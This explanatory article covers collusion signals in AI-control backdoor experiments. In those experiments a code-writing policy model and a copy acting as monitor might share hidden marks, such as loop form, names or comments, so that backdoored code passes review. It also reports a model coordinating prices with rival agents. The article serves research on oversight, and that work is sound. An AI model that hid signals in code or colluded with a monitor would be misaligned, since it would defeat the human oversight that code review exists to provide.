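# Collusion signals in code-backdoor experiments: what marks in code can convey and how false positives limit them

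## What is a collusion signal in a code-backdoor experiment?

A collusion signal is a feature of a computer program that lets an AI reviewer recognise that the program contains a deliberate, hidden flaw. The term is used in AI safety experiments in which one model writes code, a second model reviews it, and researchers ask what would happen if the two worked together against the people relying on them. The question has some practical relevance because software companies already let AI models review code that AI models wrote, often using the same product for both.

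### The task, the two models and the red team

Each trial starts from a programming task with tests. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), a study of whether language models can recognise their own code, used typical tasks from two public collections, with 257 short Python problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each problem describes what a function should do and includes tests that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A solution passed only if it passed every test within a five-second limit. The five main models' MBPP solutions averaged between 7 and 20 lines, far shorter than the code a reviewer faces in real software.

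A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a program misbehave on particular inputs while it passes ordinary tests. For example, a function that should put a list of names in alphabetical order might sort all ten of its test lists correctly and go wrong only when one particular name is on the list. Tests can miss this because they try only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Honest mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. A guide from the code-hosting site GitHub, which the Japanese technology outlet @IT covered in *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), lists errors in AI-written code that survive every test, such as a page count that is off by one or a missing permission check in a branch the tests never reach. So developers want the code reviewed as well as tested.

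These experiments use two AI models. The policy, named after the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action, writes the code under test. The monitor reads that code and rates how suspicious it looks. The red team, the people who play the attacker, ensures that some of the policy's solutions contain backdoors and the rest are honest. Because the experimenters know which are which, they can count how many backdoored solutions the monitor catches and how many honest ones it wrongly classes as backdoored. The false-positive rate is the share of honest solutions that the monitor misclassifies in this way.

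### Why a copy of the policy is a doubtful monitor

A developer would like the monitor to be at least as capable as the policy, since a weaker model may miss what a stronger one hides. The most capable model available is often the policy itself, so the monitor ends up being another copy of it. But if the developer cannot rule out that the policy is working against them, they cannot rule it out for the copy either, which makes the copy an untrusted monitor.

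In economics, collusion usually means cooperation between rivals, such as firms that would otherwise compete on price, but copies of one model may not be rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including the case where their interests already agree and only humans lose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion more narrowly, as secret collaboration between agents to get around the rules or aims that a system's designer has set. A monitor that knowingly gives a backdoored program a clean rating fits both definitions.

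At least one developer takes the possibility seriously enough to write a rule about it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and its list of safe behaviours includes not colluding with other AIs, "or other copies of Claude", in unsafe conduct. The rule is not evidence that copies have colluded.

Even if a monitor is a copy of the policy with the same aims, it sees only the code and has no record of which solutions the policy backdoored. It could pass every solution, but a monitor that never raises an alarm is useless, and this soon becomes obvious. Barkhordar and Thapa name two ways a monitor might collude with a policy that is the same model, through a hidden signal or simply by recognizing the code as its own. The models they tested could barely recognize their own code when asked. Red teams study signals separately because a signal could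 distinguish the policy's backdoored code from its honest code, whereas recognition alone could not, since the policy wrote both.

### Who supplies the mark

The collusion signals considered here are four kinds of marks in code: the form of a loop, variable names, comments, and a solution's reliance on features of its input. Honest programmers also vary all four, so some honest solutions will carry any given mark by coincidence. The share that do is called the chance-match rate, and a monitor that relies on the mark will mistake these solutions for backdoored ones. The discussion below covers what such marks can convey, not how experimenters set them up or how monitors read them.

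In these experiments the red team supplies the mark, so the models do not have to invent it. The results therefore show how well code would carry a shared convention, and with how many false alarms, if two models had one. This is sensible to test because a developer who waits for models to invent their own convention may learn of it too late. But success with a supplied mark does not show whether two models would ever arrive at one by themselves.

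The literature on collusion has useful terms, though it draws the distinctions differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss a joint strategy, from tacit collusion, in which each adapts to what it sees the others do. It adds steganographic collusion, in which agents communicate covertly, for example through word choice or the timing of their actions. A mark in code looks most like the steganographic kind, whether a red team or a model devised it. These categories are harder to tell apart when the agents are copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that two decisions can agree without any communication if they share a common cause, and two copies have nearly everything in common.

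At least one report describes a model coordinating on its own initiative outside code. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked". However, that model could communicate its proposal to the others. Two models that must settle on the same loop form or variable name without communicating face a much harder problem, and the pricing case gives little idea of how they would fare.

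### Shared blind spots

A monitor may also pass a copy's backdoored code without colluding, because it cannot see the flaw. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from one model family are not independent checks. They share architecture, training text and reward signal, so they are likely to share mistakes. Suppose each overlooks 20% of flaws of some type. If their errors are independent, 4% of the flaws get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they overlook exactly the same flaws, 20% get past both, because the reviewer catches none that the writer missed.

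A monitor can rate a backdoored program as clean because of a blind spot or because of collusion. Comparing its ratings of equally flawed programs with and without the mark can distinguish the two. A monitor with a blind spot will miss the backdoor in both cases, while a collusion signal is at work only if the mark changes the rating.

The shared blind spots seem real in practice, but far from total. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-generated code, took 89 programs that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and asked the model that had written each one to review its security. The models flagged 70 of the 89, or 78.7%. So a model is not lenient towards its own code by default, at least when asked directly to look for vulnerabilities. The figure is limited evidence, though, because every program in the set was vulnerable, and a reviewer that flagged everything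 would have scored 100%.

*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports GitHub's tests of its own review tool on a benchmark of 219 proposed changes. Two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best arrangement of a single model at the same budget caught 61.3%. Separate runs of one model also found different bugs, so even copies of a model do not miss all the same ones.

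### AI review of AI code in ordinary practice

This is pressing because AI models routinely review each other's work. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, carried out more than one in five code reviews on the site by March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base). In August, GitHub (2026) extended these automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

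The best count of AI-written pull requests reviewed by AI comes from Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for traces that AI products leave, such as a standard line in the text of a pull request or an account that only the vendor controls. They found 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI. The same product wrote and reviewed the pull request in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. A small number had both kinds of review. These counts are lower bounds because many agents leave no trace.

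Most of the same-product reviews, 166,442 of them, are Copilot reviewing Copilot. Among OpenAI Codex's AI-reviewed pull requests, 54.1% had a review from Codex itself, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code. The number of same-product cases identified rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also compared how many comments each reviewer left on pull requests from its own product and from other products. Four reviewers had enough pull requests of both kinds to compare.

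| Reviewer | Mean comments, other products | Mean comments, same product | Difference | Effect size (Cliff's delta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% | 0.15 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% | 0.27 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | about none | 0.02 |

For three of the four, same-product reviews had 58 to 65% more comments on average, but the last column shows that the difference is small for a typical pull request. Cliff's delta, given here without its sign, is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values and 1 when every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. A delta of 0.15 means that if we compare a random pull request from each group and count ties as half, the one from a given group has more comments about 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. By the usual convention, values below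 0.147 are negligible and values from there up to 0.33 are small. The averages are higher because a minority of same-product pull requests have very many comments.

These numbers are not evidence of collusion. A reviewer that shields its own product's code would be expected to comment on it less, and the gap is in the opposite direction. This is only weak evidence against collusion, though, because the number of comments is a poor measure of strictness. GitHub warns that more comments do not necessarily make a better review, and Copilot leaves none in 29% of its reviews. The larger problem is that the two groups of pull requests differ in size, programming language and repository, any of which could change how much a reviewer has to comment on. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the groups on such factors, and they decline to draw a causal conclusion.

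Two products may run on the same underlying model, and one product may run several, so the same-product comparison does not isolate copies of a model reviewing each other's work. The records also do not show which pull requests contained real defects, let alone deliberate ones, so there is no way to tell a lenient review from a correct one. To separate the two, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a controlled benchmark that inserts known defects into realistic pull requests, then compares how many the same model, a related model and an unrelated model each catch, and how often each raises a false alarm.

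## Which features of code vary freely, and how common is each in honest code?

A programming task specifies what a function must return but leaves the writer much freedom in how to write it. For example, both of these Python functions add up the positive numbers in a list.

```python
def sum_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            total += n
    return total
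```

```python
def sum_positive(numbers):
    # Add up the values above zero
    result = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        if numbers[i] > 0:
            result += numbers[i]
        i += 1
    return result
```

They return the same answer for any list of numbers but differ in three choices: a `for` loop or a `while` loop, the name `total` or `result`, and a comment or no comment. The counter `i` comes with the `while` loop, so it is not a separate choice. Three two-way choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the function, so picking one conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information.

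Three bits is the maximum, because honest writers do not use the eight versions equally often. If the options in a choice have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, seeing which one a writer took conveys H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits on average. This is 1 bit for two equally likely options, but only 0.47 bits if one of the two has a probability of 90%. We therefore need to know both which choices exist and how often honest code takes each option, which is that option's chance-match rate.

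Stylometry, the measurement of style to identify an author, is the best place to look for figures on how common each feature is. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists the features stylometry commonly uses for code, including the length and capitalisation of names, the density of comments, the mix of loop types, indentation, and traces of what a program does when it runs. Most of the available counts come from code written by people or by models at least a generation old. In a backdoor experiment the policy writes the honest solutions, so these counts are a better guide to how much the rates vary than to any one policy's rates.

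### Where most of the variation is

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, measured how predictable code is with and without its names. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had three AI coding models write each function again from its description. After removing comments, they trained a simple statistical model for each author that guesses the next token (a word or symbol) from the few tokens before it. The score is the average number of bits of surprise per token on unseen code.

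Human-written Python had an unpredictability of 5.06 bits per token, equivalent to a choice among about 33 equally likely options. When Improta and colleagues replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder giving only its role, such as "function" or "parameter", this fell to about 0.95 bits, or roughly two options. More than four-fifths of the unpredictability was therefore in names and literal values. This suggests that names leave a writer far more room than structure does, although not all of this variation is free choice. A program that opens a file, for example, must use the library function's actual name.

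In the same comparison, the AI models varied their names about as much as people did, or somewhat less, and structured their code more regularly. With names in place, Python code from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was slightly less predictable than human code, at 5.26 bits. With placeholders instead of names, human code was the least predictable in all three languages, and the models' Python code scored between 0.75 and 0.82.

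### Names

*How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that names make up about a third of the tokens and two-thirds of the characters in large open-source projects. Studies measure both the exact name and its format, such as `max_length` (snake_case) or `maxLength` (camelCase).

Feitelson and colleagues came close to measuring how often developers choose the same name by chance. They gave 234 students and professional developers short programming scenarios and asked what they would call particular variables and functions. Across 47 such questions, the median probability that two developers would choose the same name was 6.9%, even though the researchers ignored differences in format and corrected small spelling errors. They explain the variety by noting that developers can diverge at each of three steps, which are selecting the concepts to include, picking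 a word for each concept, and putting the words together.

Two later studies in the same line got similar medians, 6.0% in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) and 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021). But the median hides large differences between variables. These are some of the results from the non-verbal study:

| What the variable holds | Answers | Different names | Share using the most popular name | Chance that two developers agree |
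|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position of a lift | 40 | 17 | 42.5% | 21.2% |
| State of the lift's doors | 40 | 16 | 37.5% | 17.9% |
| Floor a passenger requested | 40 | 27 | 22.5% | 7.8% |
| Hourly wage during overtime | 42 | 37 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Benefits a customer is due this month | 41 | 41 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The last column is the sum of the squared shares, Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of developers who chose name i. This slightly overestimates agreement in small samples because it counts each answer as matching itself. In the bottom row, for example, no two of the 41 developers chose the same name, but the formula gives 1/41, or 2.4%.

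The chance-match rate of a particular name is its share of honest answers, pᵢ, which can differ greatly from the chance that two people choose the same name. The most popular name for the lift's position would appear in 42.5% of honest answers, and most of the other names in only a few per cent. Variable names, as a kind of mark, therefore have no single chance-match rate.

The wording of a task also affects how common a name is. Feitelson and colleagues wrote some of their scenarios in both English and Hebrew for bilingual participants, who chose English names either way. When the English version of one scenario used the word "benefit", almost everyone who read it put "benefit" in the name, while those who read the Hebrew version also used "treat", "gift", "bonus" and other words. In a backdoor experiment, every solution to a task starts from the same description, which would make words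 from that description common in honest code. The task normally fixes the function's name because the tests have to call it, so only names inside the function can vary.

All these figures come from code written by people. One model's solutions to the same task probably share names more often, since they come from the same training and the same prompt. Improta and colleagues found that the models' Python used about 88% as many distinct tokens as the human Python, which is consistent with this but does not measure agreement between solutions to a single task.

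Name formats vary much less than exact names, and researchers have counted them on a far larger scale. Xu, Huang and colleagues (*code_transformed*, 2025) collected 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers, with just over a million source files. They sorted names by format, calculated each format's share in each file, and averaged the shares within each repository and then across repositories so that a few huge projects would not dominate the results. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

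Xu and colleagues think that AI models contributed to the rise. In their tests, models used snake_case more than people did on the same kinds of problem, and favoured certain names, such as `max_length`. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the naming trends began before AI coding tools were widely used, and the data cannot show how much of the code a model wrote. The cause matters less for a chance-match rate than the size of the change, which was nine percentage points in two and a half years.

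A name format that half of all functions use gives almost no information about any one of them. Exact names are more distinctive, and some watermarks for generated code exploit this.

### Comments

The usual measure of commenting is the comment ratio, the number of comment lines divided by the total number of lines. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used it to tell AI-written code from human code in a competition. They also measured the share of words in the comments that are verbs, reasoning that models tend to describe what the code does. These two features worked best out of about 30 features of style and structure.

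The two comment features worked best partly because they kept working when the data changed. The training data was more than 90% Python, while the test data included five languages absent from it. Classifiers built on three large neural models of code scored between 95 and 98 out of 100 on data similar to the training data, but between 25 and 49 on a sample of the test data. Simple classifiers that combined the two comment features with one other feature scored about 63 on the test data, only modestly above the score of around 50 expected from guessing. Comments written by people and models differ on average but overlap a lot.

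The most useful measured frequency is for a related feature, lines that look like ordinary prose. Yotkova and colleagues trained a classifier to spot these lines and flagged any sample in which they made up more than 30% of the total. The rule flagged 10.3% of AI-generated samples and 0.1% of human ones, so a chance-match rate estimated from human code would be about a hundred times too low for code from a model. The data had text mixed in with the code, so the gap may be smaller for clean solutions.

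Prompt instructions can completely override a model's coding habits. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated code, most of the models' programs have no comments because the prompt told the models to leave them out. A comment would be rare there but common in a dataset whose prompt asked for documented code. On GitHub, Xu and colleagues found no clear trend in comment ratios over the period when naming was changing.

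Even closely related models can differ in how much they comment their code. In an example from Bisztray and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote otherwise identical C programs to print one line of text, but GPT-4o included two comments and GPT-4.1 included none.

### Loops and control flow

Most languages offer several ways to repeat an action. C has four statements that can do it (`while`, `do-while`, `for` and `goto`), and Pani, Veith and Zuleger point out in *Loop Patterns in C Programs* (2015) that any loop written with one could be written with another. They classified loops by behavior rather than keyword. Over a third of the loops in their C programs were provably of the simplest kind, which steps through a fixed range and then stops. Up to 82% fit looser definitions, which only require a loop to resemble that kind. So in much ordinary code the task does not force a particular loop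 form, and the choice depends on the writer's habits and the language's customs.

Those customs are strong. *On the Anatomy of Real-World R Code for Static Analysis* (2024) gives the clearest count, for R, a statistics language. R has three explicit loop statements.

| Loop statement | Average per file, research scripts | Share of loops | Average per file, published packages | Share of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
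| `for` | 3.22 | 97.0% | 1.13 | 92.6% |
| `while` | 0.09 | 2.7% | 0.08 | 6.6% |
| `repeat` | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

A choice among three equally likely options would carry log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Given how often each option appears in the research scripts, the choice of loop carries about 0.2 bits.

An average below one also puts an upper limit on the chance-match rate. If files contain 0.09 `while` loops on average, at most 9% of files can contain one, and the true figure is lower if some files contain several. The average for `for` loops is above one, so it gives no such limit. For a backdoor experiment, the chance-match rate has to be a share of solutions, which is different from a share of loops or a count per file.

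Figures for other languages are less complete. *An analysis of programming language statement frequency in C, C++, and Java* (Zhu, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) examined 54 million lines of code and found that C++ and Java programmers use `for` statements more than C programmers do. Within each language, the frequency of most statement types stayed in a narrow range, which suggests that rates from one project apply fairly well to others in the same language. For Python, *Exploring Code Style Transfer with Neural Networks* (2022) cites a 2021 study of 35 popular projects in which `for` loops were among the five most used language features, but it does not compare them with `while` loops.

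Python programmers often have another option, the list comprehension, which builds a list in a single line. *Making Python Code Idiomatic by Automatic Refactoring Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2022) searched 506,765 Python files for loops that a comprehension could replace and found 26,510. That is about one for every 19 files, so at most about 5% of files contain such a loop. These loops are a small share of the places where a comprehension was possible, and programmers had already used one in the rest.

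No one appears to have published the shares of each loop type in AI-written code. Bisztray and colleagues list the mix of loop types as a feature but do not report it for the models they studied. To find how often a particular model writes `while` loops, someone would have to collect its solutions and count the loops.

Forms of code that do the same thing may not be equally easy to read. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026) tracked the eyes of novice developers as they worked through short Python tasks. They spent 55% longer on code with list comprehensions than on code with `for` loops, a statistically significant difference. The gap for `while` loops was 60%, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.30). If some forms are harder to read, a programmer who cares about readers has a reason to avoid them, so the choice is less free than the number of equivalent versions implies.

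### Reliance on the input

Deleting a comment or renaming a local variable almost never changes what a program does, so running the program reveals nothing about either. Rewriting a loop usually preserves behavior too, but not always. The two versions of `sum_positive` agree on every list, but the second uses the length of its input. Given a Python generator, which supplies numbers one at a time and has no length, the first returns the total and the second stops with an error.

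Honest code very often relies on features of its input. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it searches, relies on the list being sorted. A function that divides by the number of items in a list relies on the list not being empty. Many programs also deliberately handle some inputs separately, for instance by immediately returning zero for an empty list.

This kind of feature can affect what a program does, so a reviewer can examine it either by reading the code for conditions that test the input or by running the program on many inputs and comparing its results with those of another solution. A difference in results shows that at least one of the programs depends on something about the input that the other does not. Like ordinary tests, this comparison only works for the inputs tried.

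Code can switch methods depending on its input without changing its results. Many sorting routines, for example, use one method for short lists and another for long ones, and both give the right order. Comparing outputs doesn't reveal the switch, but a record of which branches the program took, or how long it ran, may show it. Bisztray and colleagues describe such behavioural traces, which also include memory use and requests to the operating system, as harder to disguise with quick edits than surface style. Collecting them takes a lot of resources, because the program has to compile and run somewhere isolated in case it is harmful. Researchers use them mainly to study malicious software.

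Nobody seems to have published how often honest solutions rely on any particular feature of their input. The nearest available figure is the number of decision points in a function, meaning the places where the program can take more than one path. Improta and colleagues' data implies these averages:

| Language | Human functions | AI-written functions |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Java | 2.7 | 1.2 |
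| C | 5.0 | 2.3 |

They suggest that the human-written functions branch more because they handle errors, unusual cases and invalid values that the models' functions do not. If so, explicit input checks are less common in these models' code than in people's.

This count is only a rough proxy. It includes ordinary loops and conditions that have nothing to do with special inputs, and it misses cases where the code relies on an assumption without checking it, as in the function that divides without making sure the list has any items. Code from a model that leaves out checks will have fewer decision points and more of these unchecked assumptions.

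### Identifying a model from all its habits together

Each feature alone is a weak clue to who wrote a program, but together they are a strong one, at least for a classifier trained on many examples. Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 templates for programming tasks, such as sorting an array of a given size, and filled in the details to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models each solved every task in C, producing 32,000 programs. The researchers removed exact duplicates and programs that would not compile, then trained classifiers on 80% of the remaining programs and tested them on the other 20%.

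Their best classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two closely related models, with 97.56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With five models from different companies, it reached 95.40%, compared with 20% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3 was the hardest of the five to identify, but the classifier still correctly identified 723 of its 800 programs.

To see how much accuracy depended on comments, they retrained some classifiers on code without them. The accuracy of BERT, a standard language model, fell from 94.75% to 91.62% in the two-model test and from 92.65% to 85.45% in the five-model test. Comments were the largest single clue they identified, but most of the information was elsewhere in the code. None of the simple structural counts they tried, such as nesting depth or the number of branches, changed the accuracy of the simpler classifiers by more than about 0.4 percentage points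 in the two-model test.

The accuracy may be somewhat inflated. Each template produced about 13 tasks, so unless the researchers kept each template's tasks together when they split the data, the classifier was tested on tasks very similar to those it had trained on. They also tried prompts from outside the templates, and the classifier still told the two OpenAI models apart, though they report little detail. They did not test other languages, models missing from the training data, or deliberately disguised code. The classifier also trained on thousands of labelled examples, so its accuracy may not show how well a monitor without such training would do.

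Although recognising the policy's code would not by itself help a monitor, the classifier's success shows that each model has its own rates for many features, and that these rates are fairly stable across tasks. One model's honest code is therefore a poor guide to how often another's will match a signal by chance, even when the same company made both models.

Short programs show less of these habits. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, found that snippets of fewer than 200 tokens carried too little style to reliably identify which human programmer wrote them. Many of the short MBPP solutions described earlier are probably below that length.

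They also found that different people write more similar code when a problem is tightly constrained. On solutions from the practice site LeetCode, their attribution was 64% accurate for C++ and 94% for C#. They explained the difference by saying that C++ programmers solve the same problems in similar ways. That may be part of the reason, but the C++ solutions came from 142 authors and the C# solutions from only four, and it is much easier to pick the right author out of four.

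### Why a rate does not carry over

Even a simple feature like snake_case varies in frequency from one sample of code to another. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, counted it in a broader sample of GitHub repositories than Xu and colleagues used. They divided repositories created in September 2025 by whether any commit message (the note a developer attaches to a change) mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek.

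| Python code counted | Function names in snake_case |
|---|---|
| Repositories linked to research papers, early 2023 (Xu and colleagues) | 40.7% |
| Repositories linked to research papers, third quarter of 2025 (Xu and colleagues) | 49.8% |
| New repositories, no AI tool mentioned, September 2025 (Tamura and Tsugawa) | 73.2% |
| New repositories, AI tool mentioned, September 2025 (Tamura and Tsugawa) | 80.2% |

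The second and third rows cover the same language at almost the same time, yet they are 23 points apart. The repositories are of different kinds, and Xu and colleagues averaged over files, while Tamura and Tsugawa pooled all the names in a repository. The gap between the last two rows is smaller and harder to interpret, because a commit message can mention an AI tool that wrote none of the code, and many developers use such tools without saying so.

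The rate varies even more between languages. In the new Java repositories, 77.8% of function names used camelCase where no commit mentioned an AI tool, and 85.6% did where one mentioned it. A snake_case name, which is normal in Python, is therefore unusual in Java. In all six languages that Tamura and Tsugawa studied, repositories that mentioned AI tools used the language's usual format for function names more often than other repositories did. If AI tools are the reason, they are making unusual formats rarer.

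There are also signs that names have become more alike over time. Tamura and Tsugawa described each repository by 27 measurements of its names and calculated the average distance between repositories. For Python, this distance was 19.7% smaller among repositories created in the third quarter of 2025 than among those created in early 2023. The dates are approximate because they collected the code after the repositories were created, in some cases years after. Local habits have still survived. In five of the six languages, repositories used more similar names when their owners were closer in the collaboration network.

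How common a feature is in honest code also depends on whether the model writes from scratch or edits existing code. Xu and colleagues gave six models a set of Python problems, once with only the problem and once with a correct human solution to revise. On a scale where 1 means that two programs use the same words in the same proportions, the models' own solutions scored between 0.21 and 0.27 for similarity to the human ones, and the revised solutions scored between 0.50 and 0.85. A model that revises someone else's code keeps many of that person's habits, so features will appear in its honest revisions at different rates than in code it writes alone.

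A chance-match rate therefore holds only for a given author, language, task and date. In a backdoor experiment, the author is the policy, given the same instructions as in the test. The sound way to measure the rate is to have that policy write many honest solutions to the same tasks and count how many contain the feature. Changing the model version or the prompt requires a new count.

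## Why does a subtler signal bring more false positives?

The more often a mark appears in honest code by chance (its chance-match rate), the less attention it draws. A `for` loop in a Python solution wouldn't raise suspicion, while a strange variable name might. But a high chance-match rate also makes the mark a poor sign of a backdoor, because most of the solutions that have it will be honest.

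A rare feature can also go unnoticed because reviewers don't think to look for it. The trade-off does not cover this kind of subtlety, which doesn't depend on how common the feature is.

### From a mark to a probability

The standard measure of how much a mark conveys is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(mark | backdoored) / P(mark | honest)

The vertical bar means "given that". The top line is the share of backdoored solutions that carry the mark, and the bottom line is the chance-match rate. If the red team marks 90% of backdoored solutions and 5% of honest ones have the feature by coincidence, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

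To get from this ratio to the probability that a marked solution is backdoored, we also need the base rate, the share of all solutions that are backdoored. Call the base rate b, the share of backdoored solutions with the mark d, and the chance-match rate c. Then a share b × d of all solutions is backdoored and marked, and a share (1 − b) × c is honest and marked. The probability we want is the first group's share of both groups together:

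P(backdoored | mark) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × c)

This is Bayes' rule. It is often easier to use with odds, because the odds of a backdoor after seeing the mark equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio.

Courts have faced the same calculation with DNA evidence. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter from a 1996 report on forensic DNA, uses "random-match probability" for the chance that an unrelated person has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, which corresponds to the chance-match rate. A person's DNA should always match itself, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ratio is 1 divided by the random-match probability. For a mark in code, the numerator falls below 1 if the policy fails to mark some of its backdoored solutions.

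Suppose the policy writes 1,000 solutions, of which 10 are backdoored, and 9 of those 10 carry the mark. If 5% of the 990 honest solutions have the same feature by chance, that adds about 50 marked solutions, and about 15% of all marked solutions (9 of 59) are backdoored. If the chance-match rate is 0.1%, about one honest solution is marked, and about 90% of marked solutions (9 of 10) are backdoored. At a rate of about 0.9%, nine honest solutions are marked, so a marked solution is equally likely to be honest or backdoored.

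If a reader treats every solution with the mark as backdoored, the false-positive rate is the share of clean solutions that have the mark by chance. Looking more carefully for the mark does not help, because these clean solutions do have it. Only other evidence about the code could separate them from the backdoored ones.

### Why the base rate matters so much

In the example, a marked solution has an 85% probability of being honest, even though the chance-match rate is only 5%. The two figures are easy to confuse. The National Academies chapter calls confusing them the prosecutor's fallacy, because a prosecutor who does so presents the chance of a coincidental DNA match as the chance that the defendant is innocent.

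*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) describes a hypothetical blood-sugar test that detects 60% of people with diabetes and has the same 5% false-positive rate as the mark. The test's likelihood ratio is 12, so a positive result is weaker evidence than the mark, which has a ratio of 18. Yet someone who tests positive has a 57% probability of having diabetes, much higher than the probability that a marked solution is backdoored, because one person in ten in the example has the disease, whereas only one solution in a hundred is backdoored.

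The base rate also affects how to read the results of a backdoor experiment. If half of the solutions in a test were backdoored, a mark with a likelihood ratio of 18 would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 15% in the batch of 1,000. Applying a result to ordinary use therefore requires recalculating it with a realistic base rate, which nobody knows for deliberate backdoors written by an AI model.

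Computer security researchers met this problem long ago in intrusion detection, where software searches activity logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Only 20 records in a million, or 0.002%, then belong to an intrusion. These are his results for different detectors:

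| Share of intrusion records detected | Share of harmless records flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

An alarm is only modestly less trustworthy if the system misses 30% of the intrusion records, but almost worthless if the system flags a hundred times as many harmless records. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits such a system. He said that his inputs were assumptions, not measurements, but the conclusion holds whenever the target is rare. In the batch of 1,000 solutions, marking all ten backdoored solutions instead of nine would raise the share of marked solutions that are backdoored only from 15% to 17%.

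For this reason, some common measures of a detector can be misleading. AUROC, for example, is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. If the mark is used as a backdoor detector that scores marked solutions 1 and all others 0, its AUROC is 0.925 when 5% of honest solutions have the feature and 0.95 when 0.1% do. These values are close, although the chance that a marked solution is backdoored is 15% in the first case and 90% in the second.

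A reader can usually reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence, but will then miss more real cases. Axelsson describes this for intrusion signatures, where a broader description of an attack catches more variants of it and also more harmless activity. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports that a tool for finding bugs in AI-written code wrongly flagged 50% of the good samples, often for problems such as missing error handling that did not stop the code from working. Looser security rules cut this to 20%, but the tool then caught only 42% of the bad samples, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.1. If a mark in the batch of 1,000 solutions were that weak, only about 2% of marked solutions would be backdoored.

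In the extreme case, there is nothing to find and every alarm is false. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether a file of written rules improved the work of AI coding agents. Automatic checkers raised 31 warnings across 168 finished code changes, and all 31 proved wrong on a blind reading. Many of the flagged lines looked superficially like bugs. For example, 14 compared payment identifiers in a file that also happened to contain a decimal number.

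### How many false alarms programmers tolerate

If developers learned what the mark was, they could search for it themselves, but they would face the same false positives. Experience with other code-checking tools gives some idea of whether developers would tolerate this. Reports on these tools often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of warnings that are wrong, rather than the chance-match rate. By that definition, the mark with a 5% chance-match rate has a false-positive rate of 85%.

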